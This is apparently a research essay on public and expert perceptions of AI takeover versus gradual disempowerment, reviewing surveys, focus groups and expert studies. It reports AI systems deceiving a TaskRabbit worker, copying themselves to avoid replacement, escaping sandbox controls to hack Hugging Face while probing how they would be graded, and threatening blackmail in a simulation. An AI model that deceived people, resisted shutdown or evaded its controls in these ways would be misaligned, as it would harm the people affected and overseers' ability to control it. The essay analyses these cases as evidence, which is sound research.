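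People who write about AI risk are used to seeing it dismissed because of films. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), critics of the idea that AI could rapidly outgrow human control often attack film plots instead. Some have attributed those plots to researchers who had taken care to reject them. The researchers usually respond that the danger comes from an AI that is indifferent to people, not one that hates them.

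This defence removes the malice but keeps the agent and its aims. It can also go too far, because a writer anxious not to sound like a film may leave out what makes the scenario dangerous. Christiano described his influence-seeking systems so mildly that a journalist missed that they would take control of the military.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the drama mostly makes AI takeover more believable. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and they attribute much of the subject's influence to its emotional plot, which could end in tragedy. In their view, writers who describe a superintelligence arriving without warning make readers feel that time is running out. Almost none of the papers discussed what a superintelligence would depend on, such as chips, investment and politics. Leggett's paper was an exception. He compared an AI beyond human control to the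 capitalist economy, which he thinks can already manipulate people better than any human could.

If Bareis and colleagues are right, takeover is believable partly because of what papers about it leave out. But they inferred the effect on readers from the papers, without asking any readers. One of their search terms was "rogue AI", which is likely to find papers about hostile AI, and they ran the search in September 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*.

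There is a little experimental evidence against the dismissal effect. Green and Brock generally found that a story changed readers' beliefs just as much when they thought it was fiction. However, their readers were absorbed in the story at the time. A person who hears a scientist's warning and remembers a film from twenty years ago may hold the resemblance against the scientist. That resemblance shouldn't count for much either way, because screenwriters choose plots for excitement and have no reason to pick impossible ones.

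Films may influence which dangers people think about more than how likely they find them. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI video* compares the lessons of films and television shows about AI with what AI experts say needs to be done. Twenty-nine of the experts' recommendations had no counterpart on screen.

### What the captcha story left out

Storytellers can also turn real events into something like a film plot. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, accuses several public figures of doing this. Its author, a journalist, concludes, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." On this view, people fear a machine only when it seems to want something, however much it knows.

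The main example is a test of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4 had been unable to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. He said it had then gone to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and tricked a worker into solving the puzzle. The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that designed the test to check what the model could do on its own, later published a transcript. The table compares Harari's version with the center's *The TaskRabbit example*.

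| | As Harari told it | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decided to hire a person?** | GPT-4 | The researchers, who gave this to GPT-4 as its task |
| **Who supplied the means?** | He doesn't say | The researchers, who provided a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and the name Mary Brown |
| **Who operated the website?** | GPT-4 | A researcher, who carried out GPT-4's commands and typed back what the page showed |
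| **Who thought of asking the worker to solve the puzzle?** | GPT-4 | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own plan with a hint |
| **Who thought of claiming poor eyesight?** | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| **Did it work?** | Yes | No, because the last puzzle expired before GPT-4 could enter the answer |

The journalist is right that Harari's version makes an assignment look like a scheme, because leaving out the researchers' instructions makes GPT-4 seem to have its own motive. Tversky and Kahneman's students thought a killing was more likely when they read a motive for it, and Harari's listeners may similarly have found machine manipulation easier to believe.

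But the essay leaves out some of the machine's part in the story, which can distort it just as leaving out the humans' part can. The essay explains that a chatbot was likely to write the excuse about eyesight because the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor vision. In the transcript, before giving the excuse, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The published text contains no instruction to lie, although the researchers had given GPT-4 a false name and withheld part of their prompt from publication. The essay was also corrected because an earlier version misdescribed how the researchers guided the model.

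The captcha story is also weaker evidence of an appetite for villains than it first appears. OpenAI had already cut the researchers out before Harari told the story, in the system card it published about GPT-4's training and safety. Cox, in *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker*, and Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) both repeated OpenAI's short version when it was new. Nobody had published the missing details, so they could hardly have included them. The journalist suspects that companies like frightening stories because they make products look powerful, but says this is only a guess.

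### Does a machine have to want anything?

In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a London audience about a chatbot that learned it was due to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He said it "really doesn't want to be shut down". A Quanta journalist found that the researchers who ran the experiment, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered.

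When the journalist asked Hinton about this, he argued that an intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve whatever goal people have given it, and so will try to survive even if nobody has told it to. This is the reasoning behind the paperclip story.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the argument very old and its picture of intelligence mistaken. A person sent out for coffee, she argued, doesn't start collecting the world's resources and making sure nobody can stop her. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has used the same errand to make Hinton's point, because a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Both have a point, since a person fetching coffee looks both ways before crossing the road but doesn't try to take control of it. They disagree about how far an AI system would go to protect its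 task, which the argument about subgoals doesn't settle by itself.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, made a deeper objection. He thinks only something that must constantly maintain itself, as a living cell does, can care about surviving. A language model's existence doesn't depend on what it writes, so it has nothing at stake. In his view, an AI would have to care about its own survival before it could care about anything else, and that survival could never be just a step towards someone else's goal.

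A takeover doesn't require caring, though Di Paolo may be right about it. If a system copied itself to another server only because its instructions implied that it should, the copy would still be there. Mitchell herself told the journalist that AI systems with access to people's bank accounts could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing". The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems that trick or destroy people to stay switched on, unless people tell them to. That exception covers many possible accidents, because people seldom foresee everything their instructions imply.

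### Did the Hugging Face incident have a villain?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of several AI models' hacking skills in July, three months after the essay appeared. Without being told to, the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI said that these actions conflicted with the goals of the assigned tasks, and that the models had been working with reduced safeguards.

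On the day OpenAI published its findings, two independent research organisations also released reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). One was METR, which studies what AI agents can do. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face to find out about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran.

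By the definition used here, the agents were villains, because their aim of learning how OpenAI would grade them led to the break-in. But they make poor film villains, because they bore Hugging Face no ill will and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to stay switched on or gain power over people. There was also no Skynet in charge. Küsters stresses in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that many copies of AI models shared ways of breaking in, which is different from a single agent going rogue.

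The story also includes human decisions that made the attack possible, though none of the people involved wanted an attack on another company. OpenAI had monitoring software that would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running during the tests. Somebody had also decided to reduce the safeguards.

People then argued publicly about which story to tell. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics objected that this made the agents sound human and drew attention away from OpenAI's poor security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepted that OpenAI should answer for what happened, but argued that the comparison helped people without technical training understand it. Alexander's Moloch similarly made a problem easier to understand,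 but also made it sound human.

The incident weakens part of the essay's conclusion. The journalist had written that AI systems showed no evidence of developing their own goals, and that people needed to fear them only if somebody gave them dangerous instructions. OpenAI's researchers did tell the agents to hack something, in a test as artificial as the captcha experiment, but they didn't tell them to hack Hugging Face. The agents seem to have come up with that step themselves as a way to get a better result, which is roughly how Hinton expects subgoals to arise. The incident doesn't support his specific claim about survival, and Di Paolo could consistently say that the agents didn't care about anything.

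### Two rounds of focus groups

The incident also happened in the middle of a study of how Americans react to warnings about AI. Engagious, a commercial research firm, was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they listen. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, held in late July and mid-August, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

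The script used in the first round cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberal participants found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. According to Engagious, the script overall failed to make catastrophic risk seem plausible.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what happened at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says participants stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering. They also began to mention science fiction, including *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

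If the change between July and August was genuine, the order of events suggests that a real event made the danger believable, and the films gave people something to compare it with. People in the July groups had presumably grown up with much the same films as the August participants, but they still found a catastrophe implausible. The August participants also had the event to consider.

Engagious says its second script may have prompted the comparisons to films, because it acknowledged that AI risk can sound like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". The firm also changed other parts of the script, for instance replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. It did not publish the number of participants or their scores. Focus groups are usually small, and news about AI may have changed people's minds between July and August regardless of the script.

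We also can't tell from the effect whether participants were responding to a machine with aims of its own, because the future dangers in the script included people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, as well as AI acting by itself. Engagious also compared a real incident with the opinions of three executives, and a true story about a slow danger might have done better than those opinions too. The focus groups didn't hear a story like that of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an automated risk-scoring system.

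## Which AI danger does the public find more believable?

Several surveys and experiments come closer than Engagious's focus groups to showing whether people find a takeover easier to believe than a slow loss of control. For the most part, people don't rate a hostile superintelligence above a gradual handover of decisions to machines, although we would expect them to if villains made dangers more believable. But the studies are a poor match for the question, because many asked people how worried they were or what would move them to act, not what they believed.

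### Sixteen things to worry about

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs studies and makes online tools about reasoning, asked 403 American adults about 16 possible problems with AI. Participants saw the problems in random order and rated their concern about each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). In *Study Report*, Travis M. ranks the problems by average concern, with ceding more and more control to AI systems 7th and superintelligence 13th.

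The gap is less certain than it looks, because many of the averages are so close that their 95% confidence intervals, which show how far each could be off by chance, overlap. The top three problems clearly rank above the bottom 12, and the suffering of AI systems clearly ranks last, but the order in between is uncertain. Even a tie would fit poorly with the claim about villains, because if worry follows belief, superintelligence should have come out ahead.

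The wording of the two items also differs. The short definition of ceding control describes AI systems "coming to control more and more functions and aspects of society", as if this were already under way. The definition of superintelligence begins with "the hypothetical scenario" and says that the AI could shape civilisation "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". Some participants may have rated superintelligence lower because the researchers called it hypothetical.

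That short definition also doesn't contain much of a villain, since it gives the AI power but no aim. The aim appears only in a longer description, where someone tells a superintelligence to make as much money as possible. To do so, it may have to take over every resource on the planet and prevent anyone from stopping it. Of the participants, 203 read this description as well as the short definitions, and the other 200 read only the short definitions.

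Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. The longer descriptions were full of examples, so this is some evidence against the idea that people worry more about a more concrete danger. But Travis M. pooled the problems for this comparison, so it doesn't show how the example of a money-making superintelligence affected concern about superintelligence. A study of this size could also miss a small effect, and 74% of the participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so many of them may have already made up their minds.

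The three problems that worried people most were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. All three have human villains, in the sense used here. FrameWorks similarly found that people blamed harm from AI on whoever was using it. A human culprit doesn't guarantee a high rank, though. People passing off AI work as their own came 12th, and people flooding the internet with low-quality AI content came 14th. Job losses to AI, which nobody has to intend, came 4th.

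One finding fits the claim about villains better. People who described themselves as more spiritual were more concerned about autonomous weapons, relationships with AI companions, superintelligence and AI suffering. In each of these problems, the AI acts or feels somewhat like a living thing. Spirituality showed no such link with concern about ceding control to AI. Perhaps people who readily perceive minds in the world also find AI villains easier to take seriously. The correlations were small, between 0.16 and 0.25, and Clearer Thinking didn't design the study to test this explanation.

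Ratings of concern are also hard to interpret because people who were concerned about one problem tended to be concerned about the rest. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, so a person's rating of superintelligence partly reflects their concern about AI in general.

Survey questions about concern are also ambiguous. When 46% of people told an earlier YouGov poll that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race, they might have meant that this was probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it made them anxious. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities therefore asked 2,444 American adults separate questions. It estimated that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, while 22% thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction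 within 50 years. Those figures are more than three years old, but the same ambiguity affects newer results. Superintelligence could come 13th out of 16 because people think it harmless, or because they think it would be horrifying but don't expect it to happen.

### Terrible but unlikely

The public seems to find existential AI scenarios horrifying but not to expect them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 396 registered American voters about 18 scenarios. Voters separately rated how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two and how severe its impact would be, from negligible to catastrophic. They thought the existential scenarios were much less likely than the others, which included unstable labour markets and the loss of privacy, but more damaging.

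Two of the existential scenarios allow a rough comparison between a catastrophe with a villain and one without. In the first, a radically advanced AI overtakes the world's governments and imposes a form of rule that most people reject. In the second, AI runs the production and distribution of food, people eventually lose control of the supply, and civilisation collapses in a famine.

However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mainly compared classes of risk, and these two scenarios belong to the same class. Voters who expected one to have a severe impact generally expected the same of the other (a correlation of 0.74). Even a clear difference in their likelihood ratings would be hard to interpret, because the scenarios also differ in outcome (machine government versus starvation). The low likelihood ratings for the whole class show only that an AI villain isn't enough to make a scenario seem as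 likely as everyday economic trouble.

The voters' answers also suggest that many of them connect catastrophe with more ordinary troubles. Those who thought a global financial meltdown or geopolitical risks likely also tended to think catastrophic risks likely. They may be imagining something like Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, or pessimistic people may rate every risk as more likely.

The largest experiments on the subject also separated likelihood from impact. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant,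 the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

In the third study, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks below immediate ones, both for what AI was capable of causing and for what was likely to happen within ten years. They expected the two kinds of risk to have about the same impact. The capability ratings come closest to plausibility as defined here, but they mix what could happen with what will, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after their first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

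Reading about existential risk made it somewhat more believable. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. Koehler's work on imagined possibilities suggests that almost any scenario would have this kind of effect. Stories about a slow loss of control might have had a similar one, but no group read only such stories.

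The immediate harms in these experiments, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, are the sort that gradual disempowerment might begin with, but they aren't a slow catastrophe either. A person can be certain that AI will put people out of work and still think it absurd that humanity could lose control of its governments.

### Eleven arguments for doom

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, tested whether arguments changed people's estimates of AI risk. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of 11 arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

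That outcome covers both a sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment, so the polls compared reasons to expect a disaster rather than kinds of disaster. Before participants read anything, their estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimate after reading the argument, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%.

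The most effective arguments were about what AI Impacts calls normal human processes getting out of hand. These were that people with much more power might make choices others would find catastrophic, that AI could help people invent other dangerous technologies, and that change could happen too fast. Arguments about bad new agents, such as that AI would be like a second intelligent species, raised estimates less. If a hostile machine were what makes a disaster believable, those arguments should have been the most effective.

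But the argument closest to gradual disempowerment, which concerned "multiagent dynamics" (roughly the kind of competition that ruins Alexander's lake), was among those that raised estimates least. The successful arguments weren't slow, agentless stories either, since one was about speed and another was about people whose own aims cause the harm. The public seems to have been more impressed by people with dangerous powers than by a hostile machine or an impersonal process.

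Even that may be reading too much into the ranking. With 500 people and 11 arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. At the average rates, about nine of them would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, so the order could change if a few people had answered differently.

One of the 11 arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music, though the poll presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was third worst at raising estimates but third best in the ratings of how compelling the arguments were. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. People who call an argument about AI compelling in a poll may not mean that it has changed what they expect.

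How the poll presented an argument seemed to matter at least as much as its content. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. People also gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number.

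The argument that experts take the risk seriously performed worst. A reader of the post pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, which was lower than many participants' initial estimates. Those participants may have moved towards the experts' number.

### "I also don't understand why AI would want us to be extinct"

The reasons people give for doubting a danger show how a villain can make it harder to believe. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up with new participants, about 31% of whom disagreed, and sorts their reasons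 for disagreeing into themes.

The most common reason, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Some 23% didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. These reasons have little to do with whether the danger has a villain.

A smaller number doubted that AI would become a villain. About 9% said that AI would remain under human control. Another 5% said that it couldn't do such harm, usually because it had no feelings or awareness. One person saw no reason for AI to take over when it doesn't experience emotion. Another couldn't see why people wouldn't just turn the computer off. Two people objected that AI has no body.

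An AI villain needs a motive and some means of acting on it, and a sceptic can doubt either. Anybody could understand the businessman's motive in Tversky and Kahneman's story, but someone who thinks that only creatures with emotions can have motives will find a murderous AI less likely than a murderous businessman. Gradual disempowerment avoids this objection because it doesn't require the AI systems to have motives. A sceptic can still object that people could turn the systems off, but by then their incomes and public services would depend on them.

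Only 3% of the answers mentioned science fiction. This is weak evidence against the idea that people dismiss takeover because of films, although someone could have films in mind without mentioning them. One person who rejected extinction likewise found a human villain more believable, and was more worried about governments using AI on their own people than about a rogue AI.

The survey covered only extinction, so we can't compare these objections with the ones people would raise against a slow loss of control. People might say that voters would never allow it, or that humans have adapted to every earlier technology.

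### Does human-like language create a villain?

A poll's wording can suggest a villain without telling a story. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Two or three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities thought Monmouth's wording might have made people imagine a hostile AI. But the two polls also offered different answer choices and reached people in different ways, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

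Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such wording on 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some articles were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others were about systems that recommend films and products.

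The researchers wrote two versions of each set of articles. One used verbs that normally describe people and presented the AI as the actor. The other described the same facts with more mechanical verbs and presented the AI as a tool. In the human-like version, nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Where the first version has a recommendation system making predictions, the second has companies using a set of algorithms to make them.

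This is close to the earlier guess that readers might see more of a plan when the AI is the subject of a sentence. Here the change had little or no effect. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the two technologies, the results favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. One of the 12 was fear of losing control, measured with statements such as "humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off", but the result on this outcome was inconclusive for language models alone.

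The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of villains. Hou and colleagues deliberately chose neutral articles, so nothing terrible happens in either version, and an AI that "thinks" about which film to recommend isn't threatening. They also point out that small effects might add up over years of reading. But the experiment suggests that a few human-sounding verbs aren't enough to make people fear a takeover.

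A fifth group, of 97 people, read the "Doomsday packet". It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic describing a simulation in which its model Claude threatens to reveal an executive's affair. These texts had something much more like a villain, and they changed some opinions. Readers took a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe.

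It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control. The group was small, and the questions about control differed before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. The questions about safety testing changed too, which might explain part of the apparent loss of confidence. The worse view of AI's effect on society is more reliable because the researchers asked that question in the same form both times. But we still can't tell whether Claude's blackmail mattered more than Hinton's reputation or the other dangers in the articles.

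### Jobs before extinction

A danger may also seem real because people can imagine being its victims. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

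The test compared messages by how willing they made people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. These results are only relative, so a message that always loses to one about children might still move people who hear it on its own.

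Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate in their lives. They consider takeover abstract because nobody has lived through anything like it. This is nearly the opposite of the claim about villains, in which takeover is the concrete story. The disagreement is partly about what people picture, since anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can imagine a killer robot, but far more people can imagine losing their job.

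Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in its 2023 poll. Whether people expected AI to do more harm than good predicted their worry better than whether they expected it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job loss might be easier to imagine. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked about the biggest risks of AI, and the most common answer, from 27% of those who were concerned, was that it would erode human abilities and social connections. This harm is gradual and has no villain, and it is part of gradual disempowerment.

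A personal story alone wasn't enough for a message to do well. One of the messages about mental health read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." This message has a victim and an AI that does the damage, but it did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

The test grouped existential risk into a single theme, so it did not compare sudden catastrophes with slow ones. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge that three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a subject. They work for or with groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they argue in their paper that warnings about extinction are the wrong way to do it. Their survey may be sound, but they chose the messages, and a different group of advocates might have written better ones about existential risk.

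People can put a villain into a slow story themselves. In their focus groups, some participants saw AI's spread through the economy as part of a wider loss of control. One participant from Illinois blamed "the rich people, or the tech bros", saying they saw only dollar signs. In a related survey of five countries in June 2025, 42% of people thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Readers who already distrust the companies in a story may see a villain where its author intended none.

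### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment appears to have given people two accounts of an AI catastrophe that differ only in whether the AI has aims of its own, or only in how fast the catastrophe happens. The closest studies each change something else.

The closest evidence on speed comes from the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who studied how people respond to forecasts. They told people that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). People who read about earlier dates were slightly more worried about their jobs, but their views on government safety nets didn't change significantly. The study varied when AI would arrive rather than how fast a catastrophe would unfold, and a decline that begins next year could still be slow.

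*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment on the use of AI for welfare, taxes and bail decisions that includes something like a slow loss of control. One group of participants reads about the benefits, and another also reads a paragraph about governments becoming too dependent on AI and losing the capacity to do the work themselves. The researchers expected such warnings to reduce people's trust in government and their sense of control. A test of which danger people find more believable could use this paragraph, but it would also need one about an AI seizing power, which none of the groups reads. The questions also concern how people feel about AI in government, not whether they think humanity could lose control to it.

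The claim about villains hasn't been properly tested, and the mismatched comparisons we have give it little support among the public. People didn't worry more about superintelligence than about ceding control, they rated existential scenarios as unlikely, and arguments about hostile machines moved them less than arguments about powerful humans. The claim was meant to explain why people find takeover more believable, but there is no good evidence that the public does.

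People worry a great deal about liars, swindlers and dictators who use AI, and some hold technology companies responsible for slower harms. They seem readier to believe in human villains than in machine ones, which is reasonable because they have more experience with human villains.

These studies don't show that the public believes in gradual disempowerment. The slow dangers they cover are mostly its early stages, such as lost jobs and fading skills, which people can already see or easily expect. Only the item about ceding control came close to describing the whole process, and it measured how concerned people were, not whether they thought it would happen. The early stages are connected to the end by the argument that competition could lead everyone to a result nobody wants, which was one of the least persuasive arguments AI Impacts tested.

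## Do experts find sudden takeover easier to credit?

Experts are more likely than the public to know the argument that connects lost jobs to a permanent loss of control, so they may find the slow story more believable. But they have also read far more about takeover, which could make sudden takeover more believable to them instead. The answer may differ between researchers who work on AI risk, AI researchers in general, and forecasters, who regularly estimate probabilities and check them later.

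### Researchers who work on AI risk

People who study AI risk already know the usual motive for a takeover, so hearing it again shouldn't sway them much. But years of explaining how a takeover could happen may have made them overconfident, and some probably entered the field because a takeover story had convinced them.

The most direct evidence comes from Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020, they sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have happened, with the option of giving some of the probability to "other scenarios".

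| Scenario | What happens | Whose aims bring about the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **"Superintelligence"** | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | The AI system's |
| **Part II of Christiano's account** | Many influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence | The AI systems' |
| **Part I of Christiano's account** | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humans permanently lose some influence | Nobody aims at the loss, but the AI systems have the wrong goals |
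| **War** | Humans fight a war that wouldn't have been catastrophic without AI | Humans' |
| **Misuse** | Somebody deliberately misuses AI | Humans' |

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents gave these probabilities on the assumption that a catastrophe had occurred. A researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and gave "Superintelligence" a 10% probability on that assumption, would put the overall chance of that scenario at 1% (0.10 × 0.10).

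The medians were similar, but individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for answering at random, to 6, for being as certain as they would be about a fair die.

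A villain does not seem to make a catastrophe more believable to specialists. "Superintelligence" has one hostile agent and a fast ending, yet respondents did not rate it the most likely scenario, and 69% said they now thought it less likely than they had in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that this drop might only mean that respondents expected something else to go wrong first.

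The comparison between fast and slow scenarios is imperfect, though. Part I has no mastermind, but Clarke and colleagues grouped it with "Superintelligence" and Part II as scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control of the future. The median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%. None of the listed scenarios described gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI systems were obedient.

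The design of the questionnaire may also have affected the result. Clarke explained in a comment that respondents were meant to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The estimates for the slow story came from people who had spent time on it, which may have raised their confidence. On the other hand, the list had only one slow scenario. The Stanford doctors gave the same illnesses more probability when each was named separately, so researchers might have given more to slow failure if the list had divided it into economic, cultural and political routes. Both effects are conjecture, and we don't know which would be larger.

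In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the researchers acknowledged another ambiguity. They had defined catastrophe to include futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently short of what it could achieve because it uses AI too little or badly. Some respondents may have put these futures under "other", and some may not have considered them at all.

Respondents were slightly more worried about the dangers they worked on. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, whose author had read the unpublished full paper, people in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and people in technical work worried more about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The difference seemed to be roughly 10% versus 15%. We would expect this if explaining a danger makes it seem more likely, but people may also choose to work on dangers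 that already worry them.

These answers are now six years old. The respondents hadn't used ChatGPT, and Kulveit and colleagues had not yet given gradual disempowerment its name.

### A newer survey of specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest later equivalent. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts in 37 countries judged how much harm 24 risks would do over the next five years.

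The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Misalignment, the risk closest to an AI villain, wasn't among them. If companies and governments carried on as usual, experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and misalignment roughly 17%.

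So these specialists took an impersonal process at least as seriously as a machine with the wrong goals. But competition is a cause of disaster rather than an outcome, so an expert who worried that a race would lead companies to release unsafe systems may have been imagining a takeover as the result. The category at the top of the list, "dangerous capabilities", also included harm by misaligned systems, which is part of the takeover danger.

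A "catastrophe" in this study could be as small as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of losing control of the future. The 2030 deadline leaves little time for a slow process to finish. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that experts may have found the severity levels easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, though they didn't measure this. That is the effect of concreteness described earlier, and it would have lowered the ratings for slow dangers.

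People who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large the difference can be. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The questions and dates also differed, but people who attend an event about a danger clearly aren't a fair sample.

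### AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't work on catastrophic risk. They know how current systems fail, which could make them more skeptical of stories about a brilliant machine. But many haven't read the arguments that AI could take over, so their picture of a takeover may come from the same films and headlines as everyone else's.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the technical name for Hinton's argument that an AI system will try to survive, whatever its goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

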